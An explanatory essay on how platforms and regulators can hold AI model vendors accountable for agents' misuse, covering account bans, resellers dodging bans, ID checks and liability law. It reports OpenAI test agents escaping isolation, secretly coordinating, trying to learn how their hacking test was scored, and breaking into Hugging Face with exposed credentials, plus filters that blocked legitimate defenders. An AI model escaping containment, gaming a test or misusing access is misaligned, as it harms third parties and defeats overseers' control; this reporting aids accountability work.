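A forum that can't afford subpoenas can still reach an anonymous operator through the model vendor if the agent runs on a hosted model. The operator is the vendor's customer, so the vendor can close the operator's account without a court order. Sometimes the vendor is itself responsible for what an agent did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and California has since sued OpenAI.

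### What a vendor can see and switch off

An agent calls its model before almost every step, and each call includes the operator's instructions and the page the agent is viewing. The vendor therefore receives both a spam post and the prompt that produced it. It also has the customer's email address, payment details and IP address, but it may not know whether the post was published, or under what username.

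Vendors keep some records of requests only briefly. OpenAI normally stores requests from developers' own software for 30 days to check for abuse, and it exempts some customers altogether. If a forum complains after six weeks, the vendor may have no records left to check.

A model vendor's customers agree to a usage policy when they sign up. Automated filters look for violations, and staff review some of the cases. The vendor can refuse a single request, warn the customer, or cancel the keys that the customer's software uses to log in. Cancelling a key stops every agent that uses it, on every site. Suppose an operator runs a hundred forum accounts from one model account. Banning one forum account leaves 99 agents posting, but closing the model account stops all of them until the operator signs up elsewhere.

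However, somebody has to report the agent to the vendor. OpenAI takes reports of misuse through a web form, and Anthropic takes them by email. The forum must first guess which vendor to contact, and an agent's behaviour is only weak evidence of which model it uses. The vendor has no contract with the forum and doesn't owe it a reply, so the forum may never learn whether its complaint had any effect.

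Vendors mostly publish cases that are much bigger than forum spam. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting on them in February 2024, or about two a month. The following month, Anthropic reported that a group it believes worked for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the targets. None of the targets could have seen the whole campaign from its own logs. But these reports don't show how vendors handle an ordinary complaint from a small site.

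### Where the vendor's reach ends

An operator who loses one model can use another. OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the user, but by then the ban could do little to stop the campaign. An operator can also spread the work over several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

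Resellers make it harder for a model vendor to see who its customers are. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had made more than 16 million exchanges with the model, an average of fewer than 700 each, so no single account had to stand out. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying requests with those of other customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

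Honest middlemen cause a similar problem. If a company sells a shopping agent to 50,000 people and sends all their requests through one account, the vendor can't close that account without punishing all of them. OpenAI asks developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user, similar to the user number Cloudflare supports for signed requests, but this depends on developers identifying their users honestly.

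With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no account to close. If the platform can find out who rents out the machines running the model, it could complain to them.

### Should vendors check who their customers are?

Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and some people want AI suppliers to do the same. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. A similar rule for model vendors would help them refuse a banned operator a second account, though it wouldn't give a forum the operator's name.

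Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a person's government ID before they can use certain advanced models in their own software. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an operator with a single ID could replace a banned organisation about four times a year. By contrast, the forum spammer in the earlier example could buy a new account for a dollar at any time.

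The objections to vendor ID checks are much the same as those to personhood credentials, except that a vendor could also link a person's legal name to what they tell a chatbot about their health, marriage and legal troubles. Privacy groups such as EFF also warn that identity checks create collections of documents that thieves can steal. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a company handling its customer support might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos. A determined operator could avoid the check by using an open-weight model, so the people exposed to these risks may not be the ones the check was meant to stop.

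Identity checks can also give legitimate users more freedom. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in with leading commercial models, the vendors' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, on its own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. Checks seem easiest to justify for powerful abilities like these, where customers get fuller access in return for identifying themselves, and hardest to justify for ordinary chat.

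### The Google account that vanished during an ID check

A vendor's mistake does more damage if the customer also relies on that vendor for other services. On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account. According to Noah, Google banned the account while Noah was trying to complete an identity check required to use the models in Antigravity, Google's coding agent (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Millions of people saw the post, and many developers took it as proof that subscribing to Gemini, Google's AI service, could lead to losing their email.

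Google restored the account within a day. On 30 November it called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said the suspension was unrelated to AI use. It also said that when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service.

Google's explanation is plausible, though outsiders can't check it. It also doesn't address the larger complaint that an error in any of Google's systems can lock people out of their email, photos and every service they sign in to with Google. Another developer said that a freeze on their Google Payments account also stopped their advertising income and YouTube earnings. Noah had a viral post and a promise of help from someone at Google DeepMind, but most people, as Sharma points out, have only the appeal form.

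Some developers responded by suggesting that people create a throwaway Google account before trying new Gemini models. That is sensible for each person, but it leaves them with less to lose from a ban, as separate accounts did for MJ Rathbun's operator. If honest customers come to expect arbitrary bans, they will protect themselves as dishonest ones do, and a ban will deter both groups less. Disabling one service after a warning, as Google says it does, avoids much of this problem.

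### Whose agents attacked Hugging Face?

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and recorded more than 17,000 events. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an automated system of AI agents was responsible, but not who ran the agents or which model they used. It thought the model might be a hosted one with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight one. It couldn't identify the operator or the model from the accounts, because the agents had used other people's login details, which they had found exposed on the internet. For the same reason, banning those accounts would have punished the wrong people.

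OpenAI linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to activity in its own research network by comparing evidence from both companies. OpenAI says in its technical report that it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert notified it of unusual activity in its research network. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at another company, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised at this point that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

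The name of an OpenAI server and the storage account that OpenAI's investigators had found both appeared in Hugging Face's evidence, which further supported the match. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The attribution is therefore strong, but it depended on OpenAI noticing, asking and then admitting what it had found, and an anonymous operator with an open-weight model would have had no reason to get in touch.

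METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, provide the best outside account of what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. They were taking a test of hacking skill, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't examine how OpenAI had traced the attack or what it planned to fix.

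No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no user or customer to punish. OpenAI had built the test and was the model vendor, agent developer and operator, so it was easy to decide whom to sanction once its name was known.

### What each company could fix

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had exploited, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to the police. These steps protected Hugging Face from similar attacks, but they couldn't change how OpenAI tested its models.

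OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and began shutting down the models. By 25 July it had halted all work with the research model that had done most of the damage. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also suspended some other training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold in late August.

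OpenAI meant some of the changes to last. It is separating its test machines more strictly from one another and from the internet. It also now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

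These measures address failures that occurred. OpenAI had such monitors before July but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related incident in early July didn't understand what this meant. The 30-minute rule most directly addresses this problem, since an alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the work.

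OpenAI did all of this before California sued, but it was under pressure from publicity. On 7 August, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) described the incident as costing OpenAI millions. Hugging Face was conciliatory. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes its chief executive, Clément Delangue, as believing that "there was no malicious intent". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI in return to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

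### California's lawsuit

State officials were less forgiving. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand for information. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* chiefly accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by using an escapable environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading customers and the public by promising strict controls. The complaint rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

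EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the complaint covers other sites besides Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that in May and June OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of free software, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. It also says that RubyGems administrators removed more than 500 packages and that the site closed registration from 12 to 16 May. Closing registration is a very blunt measure because it also keeps out legitimate new users.

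California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, a claim usually brought against conduct that endangers a whole community. It wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. It is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law that it can prove.

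The size of that penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost OpenAI $200,000, a negligible sum for the company. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions recorded in the Hugging Face attack counted separately, the total would be $44 million. The court order could matter more than either sum, because a judge could enforce it the next time OpenAI wanted to run a risky test quickly.

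OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports and the stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office. However, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

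Both descriptions could be true, since a company can publish a detailed report on one incident and still withhold information about others. Pusateri's point about other labs is weaker, because if the whole industry knew that models behave this way in testing, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Two laws about responsibility for AI

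California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. This covers vendors, agent developers, operators and users.

The law doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The person suing still needs a valid claim, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. In a case like Hugging Face's, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own, and the dispute would be over whether it should have expected them to. If a customer had misused a vendor's model, the vendor could still blame the customer.

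The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for certain harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The maker of a defective component is liable too, which could include the vendor of a model inside somebody else's agent. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law.

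The directive would do little for most of the platforms discussed so far, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. If a defective agent deleted Maria's family photos, she might be able to claim the cost of recovering them. She couldn't claim the 30 dollars it overspent, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company, and OpenAI never put the research model on the market. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would probably protect the volunteers behind OpenClaw.

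### What makes a vendor act?

A platform with a complaint about an agent needs the vendor to care about it. The table compares four reasons why a vendor might.

| Pressure on the vendor | Who can apply it | What the vendor stands to lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The vendor's customers and suppliers | A customer's business or a supplier's service | Most platforms have no contract with the vendor |
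| Reputation | Anyone with convincing public evidence | Customers, staff time and political goodwill | Small incidents attract no attention |
| Loss of access to sites | Large platforms and intermediaries | Usefulness to its own customers | The platform must recognise the vendor's agents |
| Liability | Governments and people with a legal claim | Money and control over its own practices | It is slow, and the law is largely untested |

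Contracts usually let a model vendor suspend a customer that spams a forum, but they don't give the forum a right to demand the suspension. Hugging Face was unusual because OpenAI was one of its customers. Hugging Face could presumably have closed OpenAI's accounts, but that wouldn't have stopped agents using other people's credentials.

Reputational pressure worked fastest against OpenAI, which suspended the research model and began publishing its findings within days. But that case involved a spectacular attack on a well-known company. A vendor that ignores a complaint about forum spam risks little bad publicity.

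Losing access to sites can make a vendor that also runs agents change its behavior. Meta's case suggests this, since it decided to sign some of Muse's requests soon after Amazon's block. Blocking has little effect on a vendor that only supplies the model, because the block falls on the operator or the agent developer. That vendor would notice only if many of its customers complained that sites were turning their agents away.

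Liability is the slowest of the four. California sued four months after the attack, and Amazon's case against Perplexity shows how long a court can take to decide even who visited a site. But a state can demand records that a company would rather not publish. The public learned from California's complaint that OpenAI had allegedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which OpenAI's report on Hugging Face had not mentioned.
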